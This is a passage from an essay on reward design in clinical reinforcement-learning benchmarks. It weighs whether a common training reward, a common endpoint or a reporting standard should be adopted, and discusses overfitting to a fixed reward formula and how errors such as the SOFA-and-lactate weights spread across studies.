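These flaws matter less in a benchmark than they would in a hospital. Researchers can compare algorithms using even an arbitrary reward, as long as everyone computes it the same way. Choudhary and colleagues say explicitly that nobody should use their simulator to guide medical practice. Adopting a benchmark's reward as a clinical standard would require a separate argument that it reflects what patients need.

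### Objections to a standard

One patient may want to survive in any condition, while another may fear permanent dependence more than death. No single set of reward weights can represent both preferences, and patients in intensive care are often too ill to say what they want. This is a good reason not to impose one training reward for clinical use.

Differences in patients' priorities are a weaker objection to a common endpoint that keeps outcomes separate. If a table shows that one policy saves more lives while another sends more survivors home, patients can weigh those outcomes according to their own priorities. The table would still need results for different groups, because an average over all patients may not apply to a frail 85-year-old. The objection does not apply to standards for reporting a study's weights, since readers need to know the weights before they can disagree with them.

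A fixed reward also makes overfitting more likely. Researchers who compete on one formula for years will tend to keep the algorithms that exploit its weaknesses, even if nobody intends this. The DTR-Bench results suggest how this could happen, because a team looking only at the average return would choose C51.

Benchmark designers already protect against the related problem of overfitting to one set of simulated patients. EpiCare can generate any number of diseases, and Hargrave and colleagues tested every algorithm on eight of them. Choudhary and colleagues built 30 versions of their simulator, found no significant differences between them and released one. But every EpiCare disease uses the same reward formula by default, so an algorithm that exploits the formula could do well on all eight. Organisers could reduce this risk by publishing the training reward and judging policies on outcomes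 that the reward leaves out. They would have to change those outcomes periodically, since researchers would eventually learn what they were.

A more serious worry is that a poor standard would spread the same error to every study that used it. If a journal had required the SOFA-and-lactate reward in 2018, every study it published would have had the same unexplained weight on lactate. Reviewers would also have had fewer results from other rewards that might have exposed the problem.

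Several teams copied the 2017 constants without a formal standard, and no one was responsible for checking or correcting them. A formal standard would need a version number, a published rationale and a group that handles corrections, because clinical measures also change. Doctors recently updated the SOFA score, for example. Even after a correction, years of older results would still be based on the previous version.

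The damage from a mistake depends on the kind of standard. If a reporting form omits something important, readers miss information that they mostly lack already. If a common endpoint is badly chosen, researchers may rank policies in the wrong order, but they can rescore them. A mistake in a common training reward affects the recommended doses, and correcting it means retraining every policy. Any study that uses a common training reward should therefore train at least one policy on a different reward and compare the doses.
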